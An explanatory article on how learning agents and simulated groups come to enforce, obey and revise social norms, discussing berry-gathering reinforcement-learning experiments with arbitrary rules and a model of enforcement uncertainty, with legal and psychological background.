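# How learning agents adapt when social rules are revised or newly introduced

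## What does it mean for a social rule to change?

A social rule, or norm, is a group's classification of acts as permitted or punishable, backed by the way its members react to the punishable ones. Examples include speed limits, dress codes, food taboos and the understanding that nobody jumps a queue. Groups revise their rules all the time, sometimes by formal decision and sometimes by gradual drift. Researchers have studied software agents that live under rules for decades, and some of these agents now learn the rules from the penalties they receive for breaking them. Most of the best-known experiments keep the rules fixed while the agents learn, so they don't test whether an agent can cope when the group changes its rules. Coping with a change can be hard because an agent that sees an act go unpunished may not be able to tell whether the group has dropped the rule or somebody has just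 got away with breaking it.

### Classification and enforcement

The definition comes from work on how communities keep order without a state. *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2012) models a group with no police, in which ordinary members deter wrongdoing by punishing it themselves. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) explains the model through one seller and two buyers. The seller can cut corners at a buyer's expense, and a buyer can respond only by not buying for one period. It takes a boycott by both buyers to deter the seller, but each loses something by boycotting, and each has private ideas about what counts as cheating. So they need a shared source that says which of the seller's acts are breaches, and each must know that the other consults it too.

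Hadfield and Weingast call such a source a classification institution. They took the word from machine learning, where a spam filter is a classifier that gives each e-mail one of two labels. The institution doesn't need the power to punish. In medieval Iceland, an official called the Law Speaker declared what the rules were, and private people enforced them.

A social rule is revised only when a group changes its classification of acts, that is, its list of which ones are punishable. A change in enforcement, meaning whether members impose sanctions, does not revise the rule. A sanction is any penalty, from mockery to expulsion, that members impose on somebody for an act they treat as punishable. Members may go on punishing by the old list for a time after it changes, or stop punishing altogether while the list stays the same.

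### What a rule looks like to a reinforcement learner

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. When several learners share a world, researchers usually describe that world as a Markov game. At each step the game is in some state. Each agent $i$ sees part of the state, which is its observation, and chooses an action. The actions of all the agents together, plus chance, settle the next state, and each agent receives a reward of its own, $r^i$. An agent's policy gives, for every observation, the probability of each action it might take. Learning means changing the policy so as to raise

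$$V^i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r^i_t\right],$$

the expected sum of the agent's future rewards, where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

This description doesn't include rules, so an experimenter who wants one has to build it into the world around the agents. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) did this with a berry-gathering game in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*. A berry is normally worth 4 points. The game checks every berry eaten against a list of forbidden kinds. An agent that eats a forbidden berry changes colour in the other agents' view but not in its own, and the others can fire a beam at it that takes away 35 points. The agents never see the list, and each population had a single list that never changed. Köster and colleagues stress that their agents need no concept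 of a rule. Agents comply just by avoiding the berries on the list, and they learn to do so only if the others have learned to punish reliably.

An agent of this kind detects a change in a rule or in its enforcement only through its reward. Suppose that the forbidden berry is harmless, and let $p$ be the chance that eating it draws a hit. With these figures, the meal is worth roughly $4 - 35p$ points, which is positive whenever $p$ is below 4/35, or about 11 per cent. The value of $p$ depends on both whether the group classifies the berry as forbidden and whether its members enforce the ban. If $p$ falls to zero, the agent will learn to eat the berry, and it will learn this equally well whether the group has taken the berry off the list or the neighbours have stopped shooting those who eat it. In the Markov game these are different events, because the first changes the game's list, while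 the second changes only the other agents' policies.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described this position in *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He imagined an observer who only records which acts meet with hostility. The observer could live among the group without much trouble by predicting hostility and avoiding it. But he would take a red traffic light only as a sign that cars will probably stop, just as clouds are a sign of rain. Hart thought he would miss that most members see a breach as a reason to be hostile, as well as a sign that hostility is coming.

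Hart also had a simpler argument against treating duties as predictions. We can say without contradiction that a man who has bribed the court still has a duty to report for military service, even if he runs no risk of punishment by failing to report. This would be a contradiction if "duty" meant "likely punishment".

A pure reward learner is close to Hart's observer, but it can still use the difference between a repealed rule and an unenforced one. The two rules have different futures, and an agent that cares only about its own reward still has to predict them.

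### One silent meal, five explanations

An agent eats a forbidden berry in the open, and nobody reacts.

This may have been an ordinary violation, an act that a rule still in force makes punishable. If so, the eater was lucky that the nearest enforcer was facing the other way, fired and missed, or kept gathering food instead of taking time to aim. Eating the next berry carries the same risk of punishment as before.

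The act may instead have fallen under an exception. Suppose the group lets a starving member eat anything. Then this meal was never punishable, and the taboo is as strong as ever. The danger here is that a well-fed bystander learns too broad a lesson, copies the eater, and is punished.

If the group has repealed the taboo, agents should stop punishing berry-eaters, and the punishment will not resume. An agent that keeps shooting at berry-eaters is now the one departing from the group's norms. It would also lose points in Köster and colleagues' game, where an agent loses 20 points and gains nothing for hitting another that has done nothing punishable.

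Less obviously, a newly introduced rule can produce the same silence. If the berry was added to the list only this morning, the neighbours may not have heard, or may not yet be in the habit of reacting. Their silence then reflects the old rules, and an agent that reads it as permission will soon be surprised when they start to react.

The remaining possibility is a lapse of enforcement. Every member would agree that the berry is off limits, but violations go unpunished, perhaps because the members who used to punish them have left. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) models uncertainty about enforcement. The rules are fixed and every member knows them, but members don't know how many of the others are punishers. The experimenters disturbed either that number or the members' beliefs about it. A lapse can go on for years, or it can end overnight,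 without any announcement, when a few willing enforcers arrive.

Watching more meals go unpunished soon makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it can't show whether the rule was repealed or enforcement lapsed. If enforcers normally catch nine eaters in ten, and each catch is independent of the last, three meals in a row would go unpunished by luck once in a thousand times. After either a repeal or a lapse, however, every meal would go unpunished, so telling them apart takes another kind of evidence. In the game of Köster and colleagues, a bystander would have that evidence, because the eater would no longer change colour after a true repeal. Outside the game, such evidence is seldom available because wrongdoing rarely leaves a visible mark on the wrongdoer.

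### Enacted rules and unwritten ones

How clearly revising a rule differs from violating it depends on how the group makes its rules. Some rules are enacted, meaning that a person or body adds, alters or repeals them at a definite moment. Hart argued that this is possible only where the group also has rules about its rules, including what he called rules of change, which give somebody the power to introduce new rules and eliminate old ones. Whether an act violated an enacted rule then depends on the rule in force at the time. If a council lifts the ban on the berry at noon, an agent that ate one at eleven violated the rule and an agent that ate one at one o'clock did not. This holds even if nobody reacted to either, and however often agents had eaten the berry unpunished before noon.

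An enacted rule can also change while its wording stays the same. *A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems* (Mahmoud, Ahmad and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a ban on vehicles in a park and a second norm that counts bicycles as vehicles. If a group adopts the second norm after the first, cycling in the park becomes a violation of the existing ban.

The line is less clear in practice. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe, the rule that people actually apply can easily diverge from the announced one, and even a numerical speed limit leaves room for argument when visibility is poor or children are near the road. News of a change also takes time to spread. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, the seller fears only a boycott by both buyers, so a new rule that only one buyer has heard of does not deter the seller. The model also gives a reason not to revise rules too often.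 A buyer accepts the cost of a boycott today in return for better treatment later under the same classifications. If those classifications are likely to change, the boycott is no longer worth its cost.

Unwritten rules have no governing body that can change them at a set time. Hart wrote that in a group with only such rules, a rule decays when deviations from it are "first tolerated and then pass unnoticed". The rule changes through the accumulation of unpunished violations. The first agent to eat a berry forbidden by an unwritten taboo plainly breaks the rule, but the thousandth plainly does not if nobody has objected for years. The lapse in enforcement turns into a repeal somewhere between the two, though no exact meal marks the change.

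How an agent interprets the transition depends on what it takes a norm to be. Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish descriptive norms, which are beliefs about what most people do, from injunctive norms, which are beliefs about what people ought to do. Once most of its neighbours were eating the berry, an agent that tracked only descriptive norms would conclude that the taboo had ended. One that tracked disapproval would treat the taboo as in force until the last objections stopped, and neither agent would be simply wrong.

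International lawyers have had to deal with this problem because many of the rules between states are unwritten custom. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice had to decide whether custom still barred states from intervening in one another's affairs when breaches were not rare. It held that a customary rule doesn't require perfect compliance. States must in general behave consistently with the rule, and inconsistent acts must generally have been treated as breaches rather than as signs of a new rule. A state that defends its conduct by appealing to an exception already in the rule strengthens the rule, even if the exception doesn't apply, whereas a state that claims a new right may help change the custom if other states come to share the claim. The Court found that states had not defended their interventions by claiming a new right, so the prohibition stood.

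The same test applies to the berry taboo. If an agent eats the berries and pleads starvation, and its group accepts that excuse, it is upholding the taboo. If it instead claims that anyone may now eat the berries, and its neighbours agree, it is helping to end the taboo. The agent eats the same berries and escapes sanction in both cases, so an observer that attends only to its own rewards cannot tell them apart. An observer that can follow how the eater justifies the act, and how others respond to that justification, has at least a chance of doing so.

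### During training and after deployment

The effect of a rule change also depends on when in an agent's history it arrives. During training, the agent's parameters, the adjustable numbers in its neural network, are still changing. Köster and colleagues' agents learned continuously across episodes, so if the experimenters had banned a different berry halfway through, the new sanctions could have retrained them just as the old ones had trained them. A repeal would be harder to learn, because an agent that has learned to avoid a berry won't discover that eating it has become safe unless it experiments or watches another agent.

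Developers often freeze an agent's parameters after deployment. The agent's policy turns observations into action probabilities, so with fixed parameters and no memory, the same observation always produces the same probabilities, however many sanctions follow. Such an agent can adapt only if its observations contain some trace of the change. An agent with a memory can carry a record of recent sanctions from one step to the next. A language model, which is a program trained to continue text, can take in a new rule from its context, the text it is currently working from. If neither option is available, the developers have to retrain the agent. Memory and context are quicker than retraining, but they leave habits learned under the old rule in the parameters. Only an experiment can show whether those habits or the newer information will determine the agent's behaviour when the two conflict.

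A deployed agent may also encounter different rules because it has moved between groups, even though neither group has changed its own. Mahmoud and colleagues describe open communities, which agents enter and leave freely and where nobody tells newcomers the local norms. An agent that moves from a village with a berry taboo to one without it will stop being sanctioned for eating the berries, just as it would after a repeal. If it concludes that the taboo no longer exists, it will be wrong once it returns to the first village.

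## Why can an arbitrary rule help agents learn to enforce a useful one?

Agents can't respond to a change in the rules until they have learned some rules. In a group without police, they also have to learn how to punish. In the berry game of Köster and colleagues, agents start with random moves and learn both. Surprisingly, populations learned to enforce and obey a useful rule faster when they also had a pointless one.

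Every human society forbids some things that hurt nobody. In some places men may not wear skirts, and in others nobody may eat a particular animal. Following these arbitrary rules has no direct effect on anyone's welfare, yet people take them as seriously as important rules, which do affect somebody's welfare. One existing explanation is that following arbitrary rules is an easy way to show group membership. Another is that people can't tell which of their customs keep them healthy, so they keep them all. For example, many cultures that depend on maize soak it in an alkaline solution, which prevents long-term harm to health, but often they don't know why the soaking matters. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) proposes a further explanation, that breaches of arbitrary rules give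 a group practice in punishing.

### A poison that acts too late

The game takes place on a grid of 33 by 12 squares, where berries of 24 colours grow back so quickly that agents don't need to compete for them. Pink berries are poisonous, but the poison takes effect only 100 time steps after an agent eats one. From then on, each berry the agent eats earns it one point instead of four. A population has 12 agents, each with its own neural network. Eight of them, chosen at random, play in each episode of 1,000 steps. An agent sees only the coloured pixels around it and starts without knowing what they mean.

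The delay makes the poison very hard to learn about. By the time an agent's berries lose their value, it has eaten many others and perhaps run into several neighbours, and any of these events could be the cause. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Agents in populations with no rules never solved it, and they spent as much time poisoned late in training as at the start.

A sanction can provide the missing signal. A poisoned agent loses three points for each berry it eats afterward, so its total loss exceeds the 35 points lost from a single hit only after 12 more berries. The hit can come within moments of eating the poisonous berry, when far fewer other events could explain the loss.

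Köster and colleagues compared three kinds of population. The first had no forbidden berries, the second had one rule, against the poisonous berry, and the third had that rule and another against a harmless berry. Each population's rules never changed.

The change of colour that follows a forbidden meal acts as a mark, and it lasts until another agent hits the eater. It also changes what a hit is worth:

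| Target | Shooter | Target's loss | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |
| Marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |

The mark looks the same whichever berry caused it, so an agent that hasn't connected the pink berry with the poison can't tell which of its two rules is the important one. *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2021), a manuscript from the year before publication, explains that the researchers hid each agent's mark from the agent itself because seeing it would have made the credit assignment problem trivial.

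### Why enforcement comes first

At the start of training agents move and fire at random, and many of the neighbours they hit have done nothing wrong. If $q$ is the chance that the target is marked, a hit brings the shooter on average

$$15q - 20(1-q) = 35q - 20$$

points. This is positive only when $q$ is above 4/7, or about 57 per cent. Random firing falls well short of that, and the first thing every population learned was to stop shooting unmarked agents. The populations without rules learned it fastest, since for them a hit never paid.

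Learning to shoot the right agents takes longer. An enforcer has to pick out the changed colour, get within range, line up the beam and fire. It has to be quick as well, because the 15 points it stands to gain are worth slightly less than four berries. (A poisoned agent gives up less by joining the hunt, since its berries are worth only a point each.)

An agent can practise enforcement only when a neighbour is marked. Suppose that agents at first eat all 24 kinds of berry equally often. If one kind is banned, one meal in 24 leaves a mark. Banning a harmless berry as well raises this to one meal in 12, which doubles the number of targets.

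Practice at enforcing the arbitrary rule helps agents enforce the important one because both require mostly the same skill. An agent has to chase and hit a marked violator, whether the violator ate the pink berry or the harmless one. Compliance doesn't carry over in this way, because an agent that has learned to avoid pink berries still has to learn separately which other colour will get it shot.

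Agents also learn to comply only after their neighbours become competent enforcers. While the neighbours are slow and inaccurate, eating a forbidden berry usually brings a net gain. Trial-and-error learners connect an act with its result most easily when the result is fast and certain. Once neighbours promptly punish most violations, agents do better by avoiding the forbidden colours. Punishments then become rarer because there are fewer violators.

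This account differs from an earlier model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which arbitrary rules help agents judge whether their neighbours are willing to punish. In the berry game, the agents don't yet know how to punish. In a blog post that shares the paper's title, Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) write that the result appears only because their simulation treats enforcement as a skill. Game theorists usually describe a situation with a payoff matrix, a table that gives the outcome of each combination of choices. An agent in such a model can punish just by choosing to, so it gains nothing from practice.

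### What happened in training

In the populations with rules, agents learned in the order that this account predicts. Successful punishments rose steeply and then declined. The time that agents spent marked fell throughout, but a hit removes the mark, so better enforcement would shorten that time even if nobody complied. Köster and colleagues therefore also counted the forbidden berries that agents ate. That count fell while punishments were declining, so the agents were complying.

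Agents in populations with one or two rules soon spent less time poisoned than agents in populations with none. Agents with two rules at first ate more forbidden berries, as expected with twice as many to eat, and punished more. Later, they spent less time poisoned than agents with one rule. The number of forbidden berries they ate also fell faster and ended lower, even though it included two kinds of berry instead of one.

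Less poisoning doesn't guarantee that a group earns more points, because agents could avoid poison by standing still and every punishment destroys points. The researchers therefore compared collective reward, the sum of all the agents' points after subtracting those lost through punishment. After the early learning, populations with either set of rules earned more than populations without rules.

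The comparison between one rule and two is closer. The researchers divided training into ten periods and tested the difference in each, using 15 populations of each kind. The two-rule populations earned significantly more in three of them:

| Period | $t(28)$ | $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 3.94 | 0.0005 |
| Fifth | 3.26 | 0.003 |
| Sixth | 2.43 | 0.022 |

Running ten tests makes it more likely that at least one will show a difference by chance. The usual correction lowers the threshold for $p$ from 0.05 to 0.005, and only the fourth and fifth periods meet it. Training lasted about a billion steps, so the advantage falls roughly between 300 and 600 million steps, with the strongest evidence before about 500 million. The 2021 manuscript has the same test results but lists the two strongest periods as the third and fourth.

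These tests show that the second rule raised rewards for a time, but not that practice was the reason. To test whether it was, Köster and colleagues compared populations that had the same rules. Among the one-rule populations, those that punished more in the first fifth of training tended to spend less time poisoned in the second fifth, and the relationship was strong ($r = -0.79$, $p = 0.0004$). Among the two-rule populations, it was weaker and could easily have been chance ($r = -0.39$, $p = 0.15$).

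The correlation for the two-rule populations was somewhat stronger in the 2021 manuscript ($r = -0.5$, $p = 0.057$). There, Köster and colleagues suggested that the second rule had led nearly all of these populations to punish at a high rate, leaving too little variation for a clear correlation. That is plausible, and as a group the two-rule populations did punish far more and suffer far less poisoning. Still, the evidence that early punishment leads to later compliance comes mainly from populations without the arbitrary rule.

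A second rule gives agents more practice in shooting, but it also means they get shot more often, so some of the benefit may come from learning what happens to violators. The manuscript mentions both kinds of learning, but comparing one rule with two can't separate them.

### Testing agents alone

Agents in a population react to one another, which makes it hard to tell what any one of them has learned. In later versions of the study, the researchers therefore tested agents individually, using a method from laboratory psychology. They copied each agent at 20 points in its training and put the copy in a room containing only a berry or a marked agent. The copy had 30 steps to eat the berry or shoot the agent, and it did no learning in the room. The researchers ran 20 trials with each object and interpreted a quick approach as a sign that the agent was inclined to interact with it.

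The results matched how the agents had behaved around other agents. Only agents from populations with rules came to avoid the poisonous berry. Agents trained with two rules also avoided the harmless forbidden berry. They were less willing to eat the poisonous berry, and more willing to shoot the marked agent, than agents trained with one rule.

When Köster and colleagues repeated their correlation with these measurements, agents that were quick to punish early in training tended to avoid the poisonous berry later. The link was again strong with one rule ($r = -0.86$, $p < 0.0001$) and uncertain with two ($r = -0.46$, $p = 0.085$). Because the agents were tested alone, their neighbours' behaviour at the time can't explain why they avoided the berry. The correlation doesn't show that early punishment was an independent cause, since the researchers didn't vary it separately from the rules.

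When the object in the empty room was a berry, agents left the forbidden ones alone even though nobody was there to punish them. By that stage they were responding to the berry's colour, whether or not an enforcer was in view. This habit is sensible in the full game, where an enforcer may be just out of sight, but it suggests that agents would keep complying for a while after their enforcers had disappeared. The test can't show how long the habit would last, because it ran for only 30 steps and the agents weren't learning during it.

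### What the extra rule costs

Every successful punishment lowers the group's total score by 20 points, because the shooter gains 15 and the target loses 35. When the target has eaten a poisonous berry, the group can recover this loss directly. A poisoned agent loses three points on each berry it eats, so the punishment makes up for the loss if it leads agents to eat seven fewer berries while poisoned.

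Punishing an agent for eating the harmless berry prevents no harm. The group loses 20 points and gains only practice at enforcement, and the value of that practice changes over time. Early in training, populations with two rules have more violations to punish and still show little compliance. By the middle of training, they are ahead of populations with one rule because they have learned to avoid the poisonous berry sooner. Later, the one-rule populations have also become competent enforcers, so practice with the second rule adds little.

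Once everybody obeys an arbitrary rule, it requires few punishments, but agents still have to avoid a harmless food. In the 2020 version, Köster and colleagues gave two possible reasons why this second rule kept reducing poisoning while its effect on collective reward faded. Maintaining a rule with no material purpose is a burden, and agents might also be avoiding poison in clumsy ways, such as moving more slowly in general. They didn't determine how much each contributed. In the 2021 manuscript, they called such burdens a strong counterweight to the usefulness of arbitrary rules in the real world.

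In further experiments in 2020, Köster and colleagues found that the mid-training gain from the arbitrary rule was larger in bigger groups, with more kinds of berry, and with a longer delay before the poison took effect. They attributed the effect of group size to crowding, since in a denser group a marked agent is never far away and everyone sees more violations and punishments. More kinds of berry and a longer delay both make it harder to trace the poison to its source, so agents probably depend more on their neighbours' sanctions and benefit more from anything that improves enforcement.

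None of this establishes why human societies have arbitrary rules, and the 2022 paper doesn't claim that it does. A benefit to the group doesn't explain how a practice survives if individuals do better by not taking part. Twelve agents are also too few to represent a human society. The researchers assume that larger populations would learn in much the same way, but they didn't test this.

### Fixed rules and a ready-made reward

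The game marks violators and rewards whoever punishes them. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they supplied a "hefty" reward for punishing and did not show that punishment would arise without one. They suggest that in human groups the incentive might come from further sanctions against members who fail to punish. They expect that if the game also marked agents that let a violator go, other agents would learn to punish those agents too, but they did not test this.

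Because the marking is automatic, an enforcer in this game only has to recognise a colour and never needs to know the rules. A later project, *Altared Environments*, adds a visible marker of the rules to this design.

Every population that had the arbitrary rule had it from the first step. The experiment therefore compares groups that start out with different rules, and it can't show what happens when an established group adopts a new one. A group of skilled enforcers would presumably gain much less from the extra practice, while losing just as much each time they punished someone.

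The difference between the two skills suggests how agents would respond to a new ban or a repeal, though the experimenters tested neither. If another harmless berry were forbidden halfway through, experienced enforcers should know at once to punish the agents that changed colour. Agents would learn to comply more slowly, because each would have to discover the new forbidden colour by being shot. After a repeal, enforcers would have nothing new to learn, since the marks would vanish along with the ban.

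In the 2021 manuscript, Köster and colleagues proposed two next steps: studying how particular rules emerge, and studying how rules change, whether in response to a changing environment or through random drift. They also guessed that agents that have learned to follow and maintain rules would adapt better when their environment varies. In the published version, they propose combining this kind of learning with models of cultural evolution. The blog post also raises the possibility of using richer simulations to try out policies such as a new tax code, which would require agents that can cope with new rules after learning the old ones.

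## Do arbitrary rules help a group notice that enforcement has changed?

In the berry game, an arbitrary rule gave agents practice in punishing. In the earlier model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, members don't know how many others are willing to punish, and arbitrary rules give them more occasions to find out. The researchers changed enforcement or members' confidence in it, but never the rules.

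One example of arbitrary rules comes from ethnographers' work on the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men make arrows between 1.4 and 1.7 metres long, use only dark feathers and keep the finished arrows warm in smoke, although cold arrows also work. One man makes arrows 2.3 metres long with bright feathers, and the others mock him. His arrows harm nobody, but an onlooker can see from the mockery that the villagers still react when somebody breaks a rule.

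### Victims, bystanders and the option to leave

Each interaction in the model involves two group members and an outsider, called a scofflaw, who may break a randomly drawn rule. One member becomes the potential victim and the other the bystander. Every member is either a punisher, who always punishes violations as a bystander, or a non-punisher, who never does. The scofflaw complies if the bystander is a punisher and breaks the rule otherwise.

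If the rule is important, the victim gains $R$ points when the scofflaw complies and loses $R$ when he doesn't. If it is arbitrary, the victim's score doesn't change either way. Punishers give up $c$ points in each interaction to signal that they would punish, and the others see the signal. Members therefore learn whether their partner is a punisher in every interaction, whether the rule is important or arbitrary.

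Before each interaction, a member can quit the group for a payoff of zero. A member that quits never returns, because it learns nothing outside the group that could change its mind. Since the victim's possible gain and loss are equal, staying is better than quitting only if more than half of the members are punishers. Punishers must also gain enough to offset what they lose by signalling.

The density $d$ is the probability that an interaction falls under an arbitrary rule. If arbitrary interactions simply replaced important ones, a group with many arbitrary rules would have less to gain or lose, and comparing it with other groups would be unfair. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore add the arbitrary interactions on top, so that more interactions happen in the same time. Each interaction then has to be discounted less steeply than before. If $\gamma$ is the discount factor in a group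 without arbitrary rules, the factor in a group with density $d$ is

$$\gamma_d = 1 - (1-d)(1-\gamma).$$

If $\gamma = 0.9$ and $d = 0.9$, the new discount factor is $1 - 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.99$. With a factor of 0.9, the discounted number of future interactions is $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, all of them important. With 0.99, the number is 100, but only one in ten is important, so the expected number of important interactions is still ten. The researchers likewise define one timestep as the time in which a member can expect one important interaction. At a density of 0.9, a timestep contains ten interactions in total.

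### Counting punishers

Members estimate the share of punishers by counting. Each starts with a belief described by two numbers, $\alpha$ for punishers and $\beta$ for non-punishers, and adds one to the matching number after every encounter. Its estimate of the share is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

Suppose that a member's belief about the share of punishers in its group starts as a Beta(6, 4) distribution, which gives an estimate of 0.60. In a group without arbitrary rules, the member has one encounter in a timestep. If its partner is a non-punisher, the estimate falls to 6/11, or about 0.55, and membership still looks worthwhile. In a group with a density of 0.9, a member with the same starting belief has ten encounters in a timestep. If three of its partners are punishers and seven are not, its estimate falls to 9/20, or 0.45, and it has reason to consider leaving.

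The larger sample also makes members less likely to misjudge a sound group by chance. In a group where 60 per cent are punishers and there are no arbitrary rules, a member meets ten partners in ten timesteps, and the chance that fewer than half of them are punishers is about one in six. With arbitrary rules at a density of 0.9, the member meets 100 partners in the same time, and the chance falls to about one in sixty.

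Arbitrary rules also make it safer for a member that is unsure about enforcement to stay in the group and learn more. If the group has only important rules, the member can learn about its neighbours only through interactions that could harm it. In the group with many arbitrary rules, nine out of ten interactions can't harm it, and the most it can lose in each of these is what it takes to send a signal.

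### When information is free

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if signalling costs nothing ($c = 0$), enough arbitrary rules make members' uncertainty about the true share of punishers, $\theta$, almost harmless. Let $V(\theta)$ be the value of staying in the group for ever. An agent that knew $\theta$ would stay if $V(\theta)$ was positive and leave at once if it was negative, so it would get the larger of $V(\theta)$ and zero. The gap between this agent's expected payoff and that of an ordinary member, who has to estimate $\theta$, is called the value of perfect information. It shrinks to zero as $d$ approaches 1.

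The proof considers a member with a simple plan. It stays for

$$\tau = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-d}}$$

interactions and then decides once and for all whether to leave. At a density of 0.99, it watches ten interactions and can expect 0.1 of them to be important. At 0.9999, it watches 100 and can expect only 0.01 to be important. As the density rises further, the member sees as many partners as it likes while its exposure to harm shrinks towards nothing. It ends up deciding with nearly perfect information that it got almost for free. The best possible plan must do at least as well as this one.

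The argument holds only if signalling does not lower payoffs. A punisher following the plan loses $c$ in each interaction, so its total loss is $c/\sqrt{1-d}$, which grows without limit as the density $d$ approaches 1.

### A false alarm and a real fall

The simulations used groups of 100 members, with 1,000 groups for each combination of cost and density, and set $R$ to one point. They covered a stable group, a group with a false alarm about enforcement, and a group in which enforcement really had weakened. The researchers represented these situations through the true share of punishers and the members' starting beliefs:

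| Situation | True share of punishers | Starting belief | Estimate at the start | Estimate after meeting one non-punisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable group | 0.6 | Beta(30, 20) | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| False alarm | 0.6 | Beta(1.2, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Real fall | 0.4 | Beta(1.2, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The false alarm makes members less sure of their estimate without lowering it, so a single encounter with a non-punisher can now pull it well below one half. Four in ten encounters are of this kind even though the group is sound, so many members soon get a misleading result.

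When signalling placed little burden on members, about three-quarters of the groups with an arbitrary-rule density of 0.9 survived for 250 timesteps after the false alarm, with an average population of 50. A group counted as surviving if it had at least two members left. Groups with fewer arbitrary rules did worse, and those that survived lost most of their members before their numbers settled. Arbitrary rules therefore limited the damage from the false alarm but did not prevent it, since about a quarter of the groups with a density of 0.9 still collapsed.

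When enforcement really had fallen, most bystanders were non-punishers, and a victim could expect to lose 0.2 points in each important interaction. At a signalling cost of 0.0005 points, most of the dense groups, those with many arbitrary rules, collapsed within a few timesteps, while groups with fewer lasted considerably longer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the dense groups more adaptable because their members left a losing arrangement sooner.

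### When signalling is expensive

Members of the stable groups were already confident and right about the share of punishers, so they didn't need the information that arbitrary rules provide. As the points deducted for signalling increased, groups with more arbitrary rules lost more members and collapsed more often. At a deduction of 0.02 points, the groups with the most arbitrary rules collapsed quickly, while those with the fewest kept their size to the end.

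Such a small cost can destroy a group because it adds up over many interactions. With 60 per cent punishers, a victim expects to gain 0.2 points from an important interaction. A member is the victim half the time, so its expected gain is 0.1. Without arbitrary rules, a punisher pays 0.02 for that gain, so it still benefits. At a density of 0.9, it has to signal ten times for every important interaction, which costs 0.2, twice what it gains. The break-even density is 0.8. (This assumes that punishers pay in every interaction, as the paper describes the sequence of play, though the signs in its printed payoff formulas don't match that description.) Non-punishers pay nothing, so the punishers, who keep the others safe, have the strongest reason to leave.

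Later work sometimes states the result without this condition. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) cites the model, along with other research, for the claim that arbitrary rules are "essential to the stability of the normative system". The simulations support the weaker claim that arbitrary rules help when signalling is a small burden and members are unsure about enforcement. When members were sure, groups with few or no arbitrary rules were stable, and when the burden was larger, they were more stable than groups with more of these rules.

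### Does leaving count as adapting?

Leaving a group that no longer protects you is a sensible response to a fall in enforcement, but it is the only response the model allows. Members can't persuade a non-punisher to start punishing, recruit new punishers or drop a rule that has become too burdensome to enforce. Arbitrary rules are therefore judged by how much faster the group collapses after a real fall in enforcement, even though they are supposed to prevent collapse after a false alarm.

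According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How can researching normativity help us align AI with human values?*, Gillian Hadfield, one of the model's authors, said in a 2020 talk that groups with arbitrary rules "ride out the bumps" more easily and also work out sooner that the equilibrium has shifted. The article links these findings to experiments with reinforcement learners, but the evidence about shifts comes from the simulations described here. The simulated group members update a count by a fixed formula and don't learn by trial and error.

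Another problem with the test of a real fall is that members already doubted their old estimate when it began, while enforcement usually lapses without such warning. If a member holds the confident belief of the stable groups, Beta(30, 20), and the true share drops unannounced from 0.6 to 0.4, the member's estimate will typically take 50 new encounters to fall to one half. That is 50 timesteps in a group without arbitrary rules and five at a density of 0.9, so the dense group seems to keep its advantage.

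But this comparison gives both members the same 50 past encounters. If their confidence came from experience, the member of the dense group would have had ten times as many encounters during the same stable period, say 500 against 50. It would then need about 500 new encounters to change its mind, which would take 50 timesteps. Both members would notice the fall at about the same time, after roughly as long as the stable period had lasted.

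The advantage disappears because members assume that the share of punishers is constant, so an encounter from long ago counts as much as one from yesterday. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made this assumption to keep the model tractable, but acknowledge that the share can change as people leave. A member that gave recent encounters more weight would benefit from arbitrary rules again, because they would supply new evidence faster and so help it notice a change in enforcement.

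### Is one rule evidence about another?

In the model, a punisher punishes every kind of violation, so a bystander's reaction to bright feathers is as informative as a reaction to theft. Real people may be more selective, and experiments on how they generalise from one rule to another give mixed support to the model's assumption.

Désilets, Brisson and colleagues (2026), in *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, asked 314 people in Quebec how they would react to 17 breaches of social norms. The options were to do nothing, gossip about the offender, avoid the offender or make a derogatory remark. Participants then saw other people's reactions to 22 different breaches, and 15 of those reactions were the same form of punishment. When they returned to the original 17 breaches, they chose that form more often than before. So they had learned something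 general about how people around them enforce norms and applied it to other norms. The experiment changed the enforcement that participants saw but kept the norms the same. However, participants only said what they would do, and nearly all of them were women.

The same result counts against another assumption of the model, that members never change type. If people change how they punish in response to what they see, a visible lapse in enforcement could spread as bystanders copy one another's inaction, and a few conspicuous enforcers might reverse it. The model rules out both, so its members can treat the group's level of enforcement as something their own conduct doesn't affect.

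Studies of rule-breaking suggest that people generalise more readily between rules that seem alike. In laboratory experiments reported in *Norm Violations and Behavioral Spillovers* (Goerg, Himmler and König, 2024), participants saw someone who either had or hadn't cheated when reporting a dice roll. Seeing someone who had cheated raised cheating on the same task by 20.6 percentage points, and raised rule-breaking by 19.7 points on a task that involved reporting which side of a screen held more dots. On a task that people considered less similar, waiting at a virtual red light, the increase was only 6 points and could have been due to chance. Seeing someone who had cheated did increase rule-breaking on the red-light task when participants first had an opportunity to cheat at dice themselves.

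The researchers found a similar pattern among people hired to catalogue library books. Those who had to collect figures on tax evasion by celebrities were 21 to 32 percentage points more likely than the others to steal a pen from the desk, but worked just as hard. These experiments measured whether people complied, not whether they expected punishment. If expectations about punishment follow the same pattern, people who saw a breach of a dress code go unpunished would learn a fair amount about whether other rules of etiquette are enforced, and much less about whether rules against theft are.

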